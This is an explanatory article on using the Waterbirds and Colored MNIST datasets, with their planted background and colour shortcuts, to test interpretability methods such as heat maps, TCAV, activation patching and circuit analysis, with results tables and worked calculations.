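# Waterbirds and Colored MNIST as tests of interpretability methods

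## Shortcut features, and what an interpretability method is asked to find

Waterbirds and Colored MNIST are labelled image datasets for training and testing image classifiers, programs that learn from examples to assign pictures to categories. In both, the makers correlated an irrelevant feature with the label. Most waterbirds in Waterbirds appear in front of water, and the colour of a handwritten digit in Colored MNIST is correlated with its label. A classifier trained on such images tends to learn the irrelevant feature, and the makers wanted to develop training procedures that resist this. Other researchers later used the datasets to test interpretability methods, which are techniques for finding out what a trained neural network bases its output on. These methods are hard to test on an ordinary network because nobody knows beforehand what the network uses. With these datasets, at least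 part of the answer is known because the makers built in the correlation. To judge how much is known, we have to distinguish between what predicts the label in the data, what the model uses, and what an explanation shows.

### Shortcuts and core features

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about; many papers call it a spurious feature. The core feature is the one the task is about, such as the bird in Waterbirds or the digit's shape in Colored MNIST. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, instead use "shortcut" for a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks and fails under harder conditions, while *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) reserves it for cases where a model relies on the correlation between the feature and the label. The definition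 used here applies to the feature, whether or not a given model uses it. Which feature is core depends on the task. If the task were to sort the same bird photographs by habitat, an example from *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, the background would be the core feature and the bird would be a distraction.

Chest X-rays are a well-known real case. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital, and kept radiographs from Indiana as an outside test. Pneumonia labels appeared on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. Ranking the pooled images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. (The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random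 one without; 0.5 is guessing.) A network trained on both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same hospitals and 0.815 on the Indiana images. A separate network, trained only to identify the hospital, was correct on more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One of its cues was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image.

None of that proves that the pneumonia network used the hospital to make its predictions. To test this, Zech and colleagues drew new training sets that differed only in how unevenly pneumonia was split between Mount Sinai and NIH. When the pneumonia rate was 5% at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on pooled test images from the two and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the pooled images and fell to 0.641 on the Indiana images, which is good evidence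 that the network used the hospital.

The evidence about the scanner is weaker. Mount Sinai's inpatient wards and emergency department used machines from different manufacturers and had different rates of pneumonia, and a network told their images apart without error. Zech and colleagues warn that a pneumonia model could exploit such a difference, but they did not test whether theirs did. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) later described the classifiers as relying on the scanner's physical features, which goes somewhat further than the experiments. It is easy to infer that a model uses a feature when the evidence shows only that the feature predicts the label and that a network can detect it.

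Changing the feature and observing the output gives more direct evidence. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, did this with COVID-19 classifiers. They took a positive and a negative image and swapped the small markers that show the left or right side of the body. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose when an image received the marker more common among positive images and fell when it received the other. These changes were significantly larger than those from swapping random patches of the same size.

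Accuracy on held-out data from the same source could not have revealed any of this, because the usual procedure splits one pool of data at random into training and test sets, so whatever predicts the label in one also predicts it in the other. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem of telling stars from moons, in which the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons in the other two corners. A classifier could use shape, the number of white pixels (moons are smaller) or location, and each of these rules does well on test images from the same source. The simple network they trained used location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes were moved.

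Testing a classifier on data from another source helps expose a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on that data. DeGrave and colleagues found that their classifiers relied partly on the patient's position in the frame. Position differed between positive and negative images in both of their datasets, so relying on it could improve a classifier's score even on the outside test.

Standard training does nothing to prevent a model from taking a shortcut. Standard training, also called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), chooses the model parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average error over all $n$ training examples:

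$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its label, and $\ell$ the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. No term in the sum depends on how the model arrived at its answer. If the shortcut is easier to learn than the core feature, or less noisy, a model that uses the shortcut may well have the lowest average loss. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives both properties as reasons why models so often rely on shortcuts.

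Average accuracy also hides the errors that a shortcut causes. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019), which introduced Waterbirds, therefore divides the data into groups, each made up of all examples that share one label and one value of the shortcut, such as waterbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy on any group. If the shortcut and label agree in 95 of every 100 images, a model that uses only the shortcut is right 95% of the time but has a worst-group accuracy of zero.

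### The methods under test

Measuring worst-group accuracy requires someone to have identified the shortcut and labelled the images for it. Researchers hope interpretability methods will let them avoid this work, or learn more than the fact that a model fails. The methods differ in the kind of result they produce.

Attribution methods return places in the input. They score each part of an input by its contribution to the output, and for images the scores form a heat map. Write $F(x)$ for the model's score for a class on image $x$. The definitions below follow Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*. The gradient map, $|\nabla_x F(x)|$, measures how strongly the score would react to a tiny change in each pixel. Gradient maps tend to look speckled, and SmoothGrad averages the gradient over $N$ copies of the image with random noise $n_i$ added:

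$$M_{\text{SG}}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x F(x + n_i)$$

Both share a weakness: where the score has levelled off, the gradient is close to zero even for the pixels that pushed it up. Integrated Gradients gets around this by adding up gradients along a straight path from a neutral baseline image $\bar{x}$, often plain black, to the real one:

$$M_{\text{IG}}(x) = (x - \bar{x}) \times \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\bar{x} + \alpha (x - \bar{x}))}{\partial x}\, d\alpha$$

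Because of the factor in front, a pixel that equals the baseline gets a score of zero however the model uses it, so black areas never show up in the map when the baseline is black. Grad-CAM uses the grids of activity in a late convolutional layer. It weights each grid by how strongly the class score depends on it, adds the weighted grids up, keeps the positive part and stretches the result over the image. The grid is often only 7 by 7 cells, so the map is coarse.

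Concept methods test whether a concept that a person has named, such as "water", affects a network's predictions. In TCAV, the best-known of these methods, the user collects images that show the concept and random images that do not, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activity in one layer of the network. The direction that separates them represents the concept. TCAV then counts the images of a class whose score for that class would rise if their activity moved slightly in that direction. The result describes a whole class ("water pushes images towards waterbird") but does not show where the concept appears in an image, and the user has to think of water before TCAV can test for it.

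Component and circuit methods look for parts of the network. A component is a neuron, an attention head (a unit that moves information between parts of the input), a layer or a learned feature. The oldest technique is ablation, which replaces a component's activity with zero, or with its average over the dataset, to see how the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning inside a network. Either way, ablation removes everything the component contributes, so a drop in performance could come from losing information about the background, the bird or the general brightness of the picture.

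Activation patching narrows this down by comparing two inputs that differ in one respect. Heimersheim and Nanda describe it for language models, with pairs such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", but the recipe carries over to a bird pasted first on water and then on land:

1. Run the model on the bird on water and save the activity of its components.
2. Run it on the same bird on land, and overwrite one component's activity with the saved version.
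3. See how far the output moves towards what the model gave for the bird on water.
4. Repeat for every component of interest.

Since the bird is the same in both runs, a component that changes the output must carry something about the background. The result also depends on the direction of copying. Suppose the clean input produces the behaviour of interest and the corrupted input does not. Copying clean activity into the corrupted run shows which components are sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying corrupted activity into the clean run shows which are necessary to maintain it. If two components both carry the background and either is enough to drive the output, corrupting only one changes nothing, and an experimenter who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Heimersheim and Nanda discuss a similar case in language models, where backup components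 take over part of the work when an experimenter disables the usual one.

A circuit is a small set of components, with the connections between them, that is claimed to produce a given behaviour. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, search for circuits in vision transformers, a common type of image model, and obtain their corrupted images by cutting out the object and having a second model paint plausible background into the gap. They define a circuit as a subset $E_C$ of all the connections $E$ in the model. It is faithful if the model performs almost as well on the task when only the circuit carries the clean image's signal:

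$$\mathcal{M}(E) - \mathcal{M}(E_C) \leq \epsilon$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ measures performance and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance.

Single neurons are awkward units for this kind of analysis because, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes, networks do not usually keep one concept to one neuron. A sparse autoencoder is an added network meant to find better units. It learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few active features from a large dictionary. Training penalises both inaccurate reconstruction and the use of many features at once. One of the resulting features may respond to water and little else, in which case an experimenter can ablate or patch it like any other component.

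### Why nobody can mark an ordinary explanation

Suppose a heat map for a pneumonia classifier highlights the lower left lung. A radiologist's opinion can't settle whether the heat map is right, because it should show what the network used, which may differ from what a radiologist would use. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of "ground truth": the features responsible for the label in the process that generated the data, and the features that influence the model's prediction, whether or not the model learned the correct relationship. An explanation of a model has to match the features that influence the model. Yang and Kim (2019) point out in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* that nobody has a list of these for an ordinary trained network. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) add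 in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that the problem is worst where explanations would be most useful, since the shortcuts one hopes to discover in natural data are by definition unknown.

Researchers have used substitute tests. One is to ask whether the explanation looks sensible to people, which rewards methods for agreeing with human expectations. SmoothGrad's maps are easier to read than plain gradient maps, but Zhou and colleagues see no clear reason why a correct map should be smooth. Another test is to delete the pixels with the highest scores and see whether the prediction changes. This fails when either of two features is enough for the prediction, because deleting one leaves the prediction unchanged and makes that feature wrongly appear useless. Deletion also produces images unlike anything in the training data, so the hole itself may change the prediction.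 Retraining on the altered images avoids that problem, but the test then examines a different model from the one the explanation was about.

### The planted shortcut as a chain of claims

Planting a shortcut is a way to supply the missing answer. The reasoning from the dataset to a verdict on the method runs through four claims:

1. The feature predicts the label in the data.
2. The model uses the feature.
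3. The tester knows where the feature sits, in the image or in the network.
4. The method's output matches that place.

Only the claim about the match concerns the interpretability method. Any of the claims can fail while the others hold, and if an earlier one fails, the test still produces a score that appears to measure the method.

The correlation in the data is the easiest to guarantee, because the dataset's makers set its strength. But a conspicuous feature can still carry no information about the class. Yang and Kim make use of this by pasting a dog into images of every scene class, so the dog doesn't help distinguish a bedroom from a bamboo forest. A heat map is therefore wrong if it ranks the dog above the scenery it covers.

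A feature can correlate strongly with the label without the model using it. In the clearest example, from Bell and colleagues, a network that sees only shades of grey cannot use colour in Colored MNIST, although the colour is still in the data. Other cases are harder to spot. Adebayo and colleagues placed all birds in front of sky and all dogs in front of bamboo, and took the ideal heat map to be one that gives all its weight to the background. Zhou and colleagues object that a network can also solve this task from the animals, so the ideal map may be wrong for the network being tested. Settling such a dispute requires measuring, without an explanation method, how much the output changes when only the feature is changed.

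Locating a shortcut feature is often difficult, even when a person pasted it into the picture. Zhou and colleagues imagine images with a watermark along the top edge for one class and along the bottom edge for the other. A model could check only the top edge and treat an empty strip there as a sign of the second class. The correct heat map for a second-class image would then highlight the empty top edge, and a tester who expected the bottom edge would mark it wrong. In Colored MNIST, the colour is on the same pixels as the digit, so a map that highlights the digit fits a model that uses colour as well as one that uses shape. Locating the feature is harder still for component and circuit methods. Planting a background fixes its place in the photograph, but training determines which neurons or attention heads carry it, and the tools for finding them, ablation and patching, are among the methods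 under test.

Even comparing a method's output with the location of the planted feature requires a standard, and a poorly chosen one can make the method look better or worse than it is. If the planted background fills most of the image, a map that scattered its scores at random would put most of the total on the background and appear to succeed. A map that traced the bird's outline, merely because outlines produce strong signals in many networks, would seem sensible to most people, but it would be wrong if the model relied on the water.

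## How Waterbirds ties birds to backgrounds

Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds to compare training procedures and needed a shortcut whose strength they could set. They couldn't choose the background behind a bird in an ordinary photograph, so they cut birds out of one collection of photographs and pasted them onto scenes from another.

### Building the images

The birds come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a collection of photographs of 200 species. Each photograph has a species label and a mask that marks the bird's pixels. Sagawa and colleagues grouped the species into two classes. The waterbirds are seabirds (albatross, auklet, cormorant, frigatebird, fulmar, gull, jaeger, kittiwake, pelican, puffin and tern) and the birds they list as waterfowl (gadwall, grebe, mallard, merganser, guillemot and Pacific loon). Every other species is a landbird.

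The backgrounds come from Places, a collection of scene photographs. Oceans and natural lakes serve as water, bamboo forests and broadleaf forests as land. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds went onto water and 5% onto land, and 95% of the landbirds went onto land and 5% onto water. That gives four groups, with the sizes that *ExMap* (2024) lists:

| Group | Training images | Share of training set |
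|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| All | 4,795 | 100% |

The 240 training images of landbirds on water and waterbirds on land are the exceptions to the planted correlation. A model that classified birds by background alone would get only these images wrong.

For testing, Sagawa and colleagues kept CUB's official test set of 5,794 images. They set aside a random fifth of CUB's training photographs (1,199 images) as a validation set, used to choose settings such as the length of training. In both sets, half the birds of each class stand on land and half on water. With the 95/5 split, the test set would have held too few exceptions to measure accuracy on them reliably. With the even split, *SwordBench* (2026) counts 133 waterbirds on land in the validation set and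 642 in the test set. Sagawa and colleagues warn that in a real application the validation set would be as skewed as the training data, which would make choosing settings by worst-group accuracy harder and noisier.

The balanced test set makes average accuracy awkward to report. On it, a model that looked only at the background would be right half the time, instead of the 95% that a developer who knew nothing of the shortcut would see. To recover the developer's figure, Sagawa and colleagues measure the accuracy in each group and weight it by the group's share of the training set:

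$$\text{average accuracy} = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{n}\,\text{acc}_g$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training images in group $g$ and $n$ is 4,795. Waterbirds on land have a weight of 1.2%, so a model could go from getting all of them right to getting all of them wrong and lose barely more than one point of average accuracy.

### What trained models do with the background

Sagawa and colleagues trained a pretrained ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. After 300 passes through the data with standard training, the network fit every training image, including those of birds on atypical backgrounds. On the test set, its average accuracy was 97.3% and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%.

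They compared it with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high loss, and scales each update by the weight of the example's group. Every training image therefore needs a background label before training starts. The table gives test accuracies in per cent for both procedures.

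| ResNet-50 setting | Standard: average | Standard: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 passes, usual weight penalty | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Strong weight penalty | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| One pass | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |
| Best settings from a search | 97.0 | 63.7 | 93.5 | 91.4 |

The weight penalty adds $\lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss, which discourages large parameters and keeps the network from fitting every image. The strong version raised $\lambda$ from 0.0001 to 1.0 and also needed a learning rate a hundred times lower, so the penalty wasn't the only change. With either a strong penalty or a single pass over the data, the model can't fit every image, and standard training then fails to fit the ones whose errors raise the average loss least. Its worst-group accuracy on the training set was 35.7% with the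 strong penalty and 7.1% after one pass, which corresponds to 20 and 4 of the 56 waterbirds on land. Group DRO can't lower its loss by sacrificing this group, so it benefits from the same restrictions that badly hurt standard training.

Sagawa and colleagues say that without such restrictions the two procedures perform similarly, because a model that fits every training image leaves group DRO nothing to correct. This holds for the celebrity-face dataset they also tested, where both procedures scored 41.1%, but on Waterbirds group DRO was already 17 points ahead.

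All these models learned from the same 4,795 images, yet their worst-group accuracies run from 6.7% to 91.4%. The 95/5 pairing fixes how well the background predicts the label, but how strongly a model relies on the background also depends on the training procedure, the length of training, the weight penalty and the choice of images within the groups. *Mind the Tail* (2026) compares training subsets drawn from Waterbirds with the same quota from each group, and worst-group accuracy was 52.2% with difficult examples and 64.0% with easy ones. Seemingly minor changes to the training recipe can matter as much. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, report 74.9% for a ResNet-50 after standard training, against 60.0% and 63.7% in the original experiments. So a tester can't assume that a model relies on the background as much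 as a model in another paper did, even if the two share an architecture.

Worst-group accuracy is also an imperfect measure of reliance on the background, because waterbirds make up only 23% of the training images. When an image is unclear, "landbird" is therefore the safer guess. A model that labeled every image "landbird" would have a worst-group accuracy of zero without using the background. Low accuracy on waterbirds on land can therefore result from reliance on the background, the rarity of waterbirds, or both.

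The published averages can be used to roughly separate the effect of the background from that of class rarity. The standard model scores 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group, assumed here to be waterbirds on land. Even if the model classified every landbird correctly, landbirds would contribute only 76.8 points to the average. Waterbirds on land contribute another 0.7. The remaining 19.8 points must come from waterbirds on water, which have a weight of 22.0%, so the model classified at least about 90% of them correctly. Both groups are waterbirds, so class rarity alone can't explain a gap of about 30 points between them. For the one-pass model, the same calculation gives at least 77% on water, compared with 6.7% on land. This is good evidence that both models used the background, though placing the same bird on both backgrounds would measure its effect more directly.

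### Errors in the images and labels

The planted correlation is exact, but some of the images and labels contain errors. In *MaskTune*, Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) report two kinds, which they found while testing a training method that hides the regions a heat map highlights. Some of the Places photographs already contain birds, so an image labelled "landbird" may show a landbird in front and a waterbird behind it. Some landbird species are also mislabelled as waterbirds, which the paper attributes to similar species names.

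A list in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) shows how this could happen. It sorts CUB species into water and land birds, and it puts the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee under water. All three are songbirds of dry land, but their names contain the letters "tern". The Green-tailed Towhee, whose name doesn't contain those letters, is under land. A text search for "tern" would produce these mistakes, though it's only a guess that Waterbirds got its errors that way. The copy of Waterbirds on Hugging Face gives the species, label and background of each image, so a tester can at least check the labels.

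Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues manually removed the images with extra birds and corrected the labels. Standard training on the cleaned dataset reached a worst-group accuracy of 80.8%, which they present as a rise from the original paper's 60%. Some of that rise probably has other causes, because Roder and Schweighofer got 74.9% from standard training with the original group sizes. None of these researchers used the same training recipe on both the original and cleaned datasets, so the effect of the errors remains uncertain.

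The extra birds cause a different problem for tests of explanations. The CUB mask covers only the pasted bird, so if a model responds to a second bird in the scenery, a correct heat map will highlight an area outside the mask. A tester who uses the mask will then conclude that the model relies on the background, although it may have been classifying a bird, as the task asks, but not the pasted one.

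The smallest group has only 56 training images, so a model can fit them and still fail on new ones. In the group DRO model with the strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test for the smallest group and by 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues partly made up for this by adding a term $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, which gives small groups more weight in training, and worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%. A low score may therefore come partly from a shortage of examples, and not only from reliance on the background.

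The small number of images also makes the scores noisy. At an accuracy of 60%, the standard error is about 4 points on the 133 validation images and 2 points on the 642 test images. At an accuracy of 92%, the standard error on the test images is still about 1 point, which is more than the gap between many competing methods.

### Waterbirds-100 and recent scores

In Waterbirds-100, a harder version of the dataset, every training waterbird is on water and every training landbird is on land, while the test set stays balanced. The training labels would therefore be the same if the task were to identify the background instead of the bird.

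Even so, models rely only partly on the background. Roder and Schweighofer trained a ResNet-50 on only the two large groups, where bird type and background are perfectly correlated. Its worst-group accuracy was 33.4%, while a model that used only the background would have scored zero. Perhaps the pretrained network could already tell many birds apart.

Methods that learn from the exceptions have none to learn from here. Group DRO fell from 82.2% with exceptions to 27.6% without them, because a maximum over groups can't include a group with no images. Deep feature reweighting, which retrains the last layer on data balanced across the groups, fell from 90.7% to 15.1%.

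Two methods from 2026 get around this by creating the missing images. AutoBackSwap, by Roder and Schweighofer, starts with 287 training images in which one annotator marked the patches containing the bird, which took a little over four hours. A small network learns from these to find the bird in the other images. A second network fills the hole the bird leaves, and training then places each bird on backgrounds drawn evenly from both classes. The quality of the filling hardly matters, since replacing the second network with the average colour of the remaining background lowered worst-group accuracy by only about two points.

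Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, change the network before it sees the task. They work with CLIP and SigLIP 2, models that learned to match images with captions, and use the fact that these represent a scene as roughly the sum of a part for the object and a part for the background. If $v_{\text{fg}}$ is the part for a bird and $v_{\text{bg}}^{(k)}$ the part for the $k$-th background, the average over $K$ random backgrounds is

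$$a \approx v_{\text{fg}} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_{\text{bg}}^{(k)}$$

With many backgrounds, the second term approaches the same value for every bird, so it carries no information about the class. Zaazou and Thomas then train the network to output each bird's $a$ on any background, a procedure they call background-invariant anchor pre-training (BAP). For the classification task, they freeze the network and train only a linear classifier on top.

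The table gives worst-group accuracies in per cent. The CLIP and SigLIP 2 rows come from Zaazou and Thomas, and the other rows from Roder and Schweighofer. ViT stands for vision transformer.

| Model and training | With exceptions | Without exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 74.9 | 33.4 |
| ResNet-50, AutoBackSwap | 93.0 | 92.2 |
| ViT, standard | 63.1 | 21.4 |
| ViT, AutoBackSwap | 90.8 | 89.8 |
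| CLIP, linear classifier | 61.6 | 24.5 |
| CLIP, BAP and linear classifier | 92.1 | 91.8 |
| SigLIP 2, linear classifier | 67.4 | 21.9 |
| SigLIP 2, BAP and linear classifier | 93.2 | 92.7 |

With ordinary training, newer networks do no better than ResNet-50. The high scores come from training designed by people who knew that the background was the shortcut. For BAP on Waterbirds, the pre-training images come from CUB and Places, so the network has already trained on birds against the wrong backgrounds before the task begins. To measure the effect of this exposure, Zaazou and Thomas trained on the same composite images with ordinary class labels. This control scored 71.4% with CLIP and 76.8% with SigLIP 2 on Waterbirds-100, so exposure accounts for well over half of the gain and the anchors for the rest.

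A high score on pasted birds may also not predict accuracy on real photographs. When Zaazou and Thomas replaced the anchors with two random vectors, one for each class, the model still had a worst-group accuracy of 90.2% on synthetic images like those it had trained on. On real images, it fell as low as 11.7%.

Roder and Schweighofer also tested large general-purpose models without training them on Waterbirds. A large version of CLIP had a worst-group accuracy of 31.5%, and SAM 3, a model that outlines whatever object a user names, had 38.0%. Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about images, reached 70.6% when prompted to ignore the background, and considerably less without that instruction. Zaazou and Thomas got 51.3% from a smaller CLIP, so the figures depend a good deal on the version and the set-up. None of these models learned the task from the planted 95/5 pairing. Their errors may come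 from associations between birds and habitats in their own training data, or from counting different species as waterbirds than the dataset does. The effect of the prompt on Qwen3-VL suggests that the background causes at least some of that model's errors.

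## How Colored MNIST ties colours to labels

Apart from some labelling errors, the bird determines the label in Waterbirds, so a model that recognised every bird would gain nothing from the background. In Colored MNIST, a model that recognises every digit still gets a quarter of the labels wrong if it uses only the shape, and the colour supplies some of the missing information. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, designed the dataset this way so that any procedure that only minimises training error would tend to use the colour. This design works well for comparing training procedures but complicates tests of explanations, because the best predictor on the training data uses both colour and shape.

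### The recipe and the first results

MNIST is a collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues turn each image into an example for a task with two classes:

1. Give the image a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip this label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, which the model has to predict.
3. Copy the final label into a colour code, and flip the copy with a probability that depends on the environment.
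4. Colour the image red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

An environment is a set of data that comes from one source or one set of conditions. Colour agrees with the label in 80% of the images in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment. Shape agrees with the label in 75% of the images in all three. In the Waterbirds test set the shortcut is uninformative, but in the Colored MNIST test set it usually indicates the wrong label, so a model that relies on it does worse than guessing.

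There are two training environments because invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the training method that Arjovsky and colleagues propose, needs to see the shortcut vary in strength. IRM looks for an internal representation $\Phi$ of the image and a classifier $w$ on top of it, such that the same $w$ is the best possible one in every training environment:

$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for all } e$$

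where $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. Each constraint contains an optimisation problem of its own, which makes this hard to solve. In practice, Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraints with a penalty and call the result IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\lVert \nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\rVert^2$$

Now $\Phi$ outputs the score itself and $w$ is a multiplier fixed at 1. The gradient in each environment measures whether scaling all the scores up or down would lower the loss there. Suppose a model uses only colour and is 85% confident in every answer. It is overconfident in the first environment, where colour is right 80% of the time, and underconfident in the second, where colour is right 90% of the time. Smaller scores would lower the loss in the first environment and larger scores would lower it in the second, so the model is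 penalised in both. A model that uses only shape and is 75% confident is not penalised in either environment.

Arjovsky and colleagues trained small fully connected networks and averaged the results over ten runs. The table gives accuracies in per cent. The last two rows follow from how the dataset is built and involve no trained network.

| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
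| Standard training | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Standard training, greyscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Perfect use of shape alone | 75 | 75 |
| Perfect use of colour alone | 85 | 10 |

The greyscale network receives no colour information, which makes it a clean model, and its accuracy is within two percentage points of the limit for a model that uses only shape. Such a model has to be built from the original digits, because the usual conversion from colour to greyscale gives green more weight than red. Green digits would therefore be brighter, and the network could infer colour from brightness.

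The IRM network performs less consistently, with accuracy dropping by about four points between training and test. Arjovsky and colleagues also found that the relation between its scores and the labels still varied somewhat across environments, particularly at extreme scores. They suspect that too few examples had extreme scores to estimate the differences well.

### What the best predictor does with colour and shape

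Arjovsky and colleagues write that the standard model classifies "mainly based on color". A good explanation of that model may still show features other than colour, so a tester would be mistaken to treat colour as the only correct answer. A short calculation from the recipe shows why.

Pool the two training environments, assuming that they are equally large and that both labels are equally common. Colour then agrees with the label 85% of the time and shape 75% of the time. Since the recipe flips the label and the colour code independently, colour and shape are independent once the label is given, and their evidence adds up on the scale of log-odds:

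$$\ln \frac{P(y=1 \mid \text{colour}, \text{shape})}{P(y=0 \mid \text{colour}, \text{shape})} = \pm \ln\frac{0.85}{0.15} \pm \ln\frac{0.75}{0.25} = \pm 1.73 \pm 1.10$$

The colour term is positive for red, and the shape term is positive for the digits 5 to 9.

| Image | Log-odds of label 1 | Probability of label 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Red, 5 to 9 | 2.83 | 94% |
| Red, 0 to 4 | 0.64 | 65% |
| Green, 5 to 9 | −0.64 | 35% |
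| Green, 0 to 4 | −2.83 | 6% |

The best predictor predicts 1 for every red image and 0 for every green one, so colour alone determines the predicted label. But shape still affects the probability of label 1, which for a red image is 65% if the shape indicates 0 and 94% if it indicates 1. When colour and shape agree, shape contributes 1.10 of the total log-odds of 2.83, or about 39%. Measuring reliance by changing one feature and holding the other fixed gives the same ratio, since changing the colour shifts the log-odds by 3.47 and changing the shape shifts them by 2.20.

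In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) got matching numbers with a different method. They reduced Colored MNIST to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, and calculated the predictor with the lowest squared error. On a scale from −1 to 1, it outputs 0.89 for a red image of a high digit and 0.31 for a red image of a low digit, which correspond to the 94% and 65% in the table.

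When colour and shape agree, a heat map for the best predictor would be correct to give 39% of its weight to shape. A tester who expected "colour only" would lower that map's score and give a perfect score to a map that missed more than a third of the evidence. Accuracy can't reveal this mistake either, because the best predictor and a rule that uses only colour give the same answer for every image. Both score 85% on new images from the training environments and 10% on the test environment.

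The trained network matches neither. No rule based on colour and shape can average more than 85% accuracy on new images from the training environments, so the network's 87.4% on its training data suggests that it memorised some of the labels. To memorise the label of an image whose colour is misleading, it has to use something about the digit.

Its test score also shows that shape sometimes changes the answer. Colour and shape point to different labels in 70% of the test images. Shape is right in 67.5 of those 70 points and colour in the other 2.5. If the network follows shape in a fraction $q$ of these conflicts, and goes along with both features when they agree, its test accuracy is

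$$0.10 + 0.65\,q$$

An accuracy of 17.1% gives a $q$ of about 0.11, so the network's prediction matched the shape in roughly one conflict out of nine. The estimate is rough because it assumes that the network recognises every digit.

Training with IRM doesn't guarantee that a model relies less on colour. Kamath and colleagues made shape the stronger feature by flipping 10% of the labels and setting the colour error to 20% in one training environment and 25% in the other. They compared standard training with the version of IRM that IRMv1 approximates, in which the classifier is a single multiplier. Both predictors decided by shape, but when the colour switched from agreeing with the shape to contradicting it, the output fell from 0.94 to 0.45 under standard training and from 0.96 to 0.29 under this version of IRM. The IRM predictor was more sensitive to colour, and its loss in a test environment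 with reversed colours was 0.38, against 0.28 for standard training. The full version of IRM, with an unrestricted classifier, did ignore colour, but it is not easy to train.

### Where the colour gets its information

In the original Colored MNIST, the colour is a noisy copy of the label. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, call this the anti-causal version, because the model predicts the label from one of the label's effects. They doubt that many real datasets work this way, especially ones that people label by looking at the images. They also built three other versions.

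The selection version gives each digit a random colour and flips no labels. An image enters the first training environment with probability 0.9 if its colour matches the label and 0.1 if it doesn't. These probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 in the second environment, and 0.1 and 0.9 in the test environment, so colour agrees with the label exactly as often as in the original. But the digit now determines the label, as the bird does in Waterbirds, so colour gives no extra information to a model that can recognise the digit.

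In the confounded version, the colour is a noisy copy of the flip. Let $N$ be 1 if the recipe flipped the label and 0 if it didn't, and let $N^e$ be the colour error in environment $e$. Then

$$\text{original: } C = Y \oplus N^e \qquad\qquad \text{confounded: } C = N \oplus N^e$$

where $Y$ is the final label and $\oplus$ gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A hybrid version uses the original rule for 80% of the images and the confounded rule for the rest.

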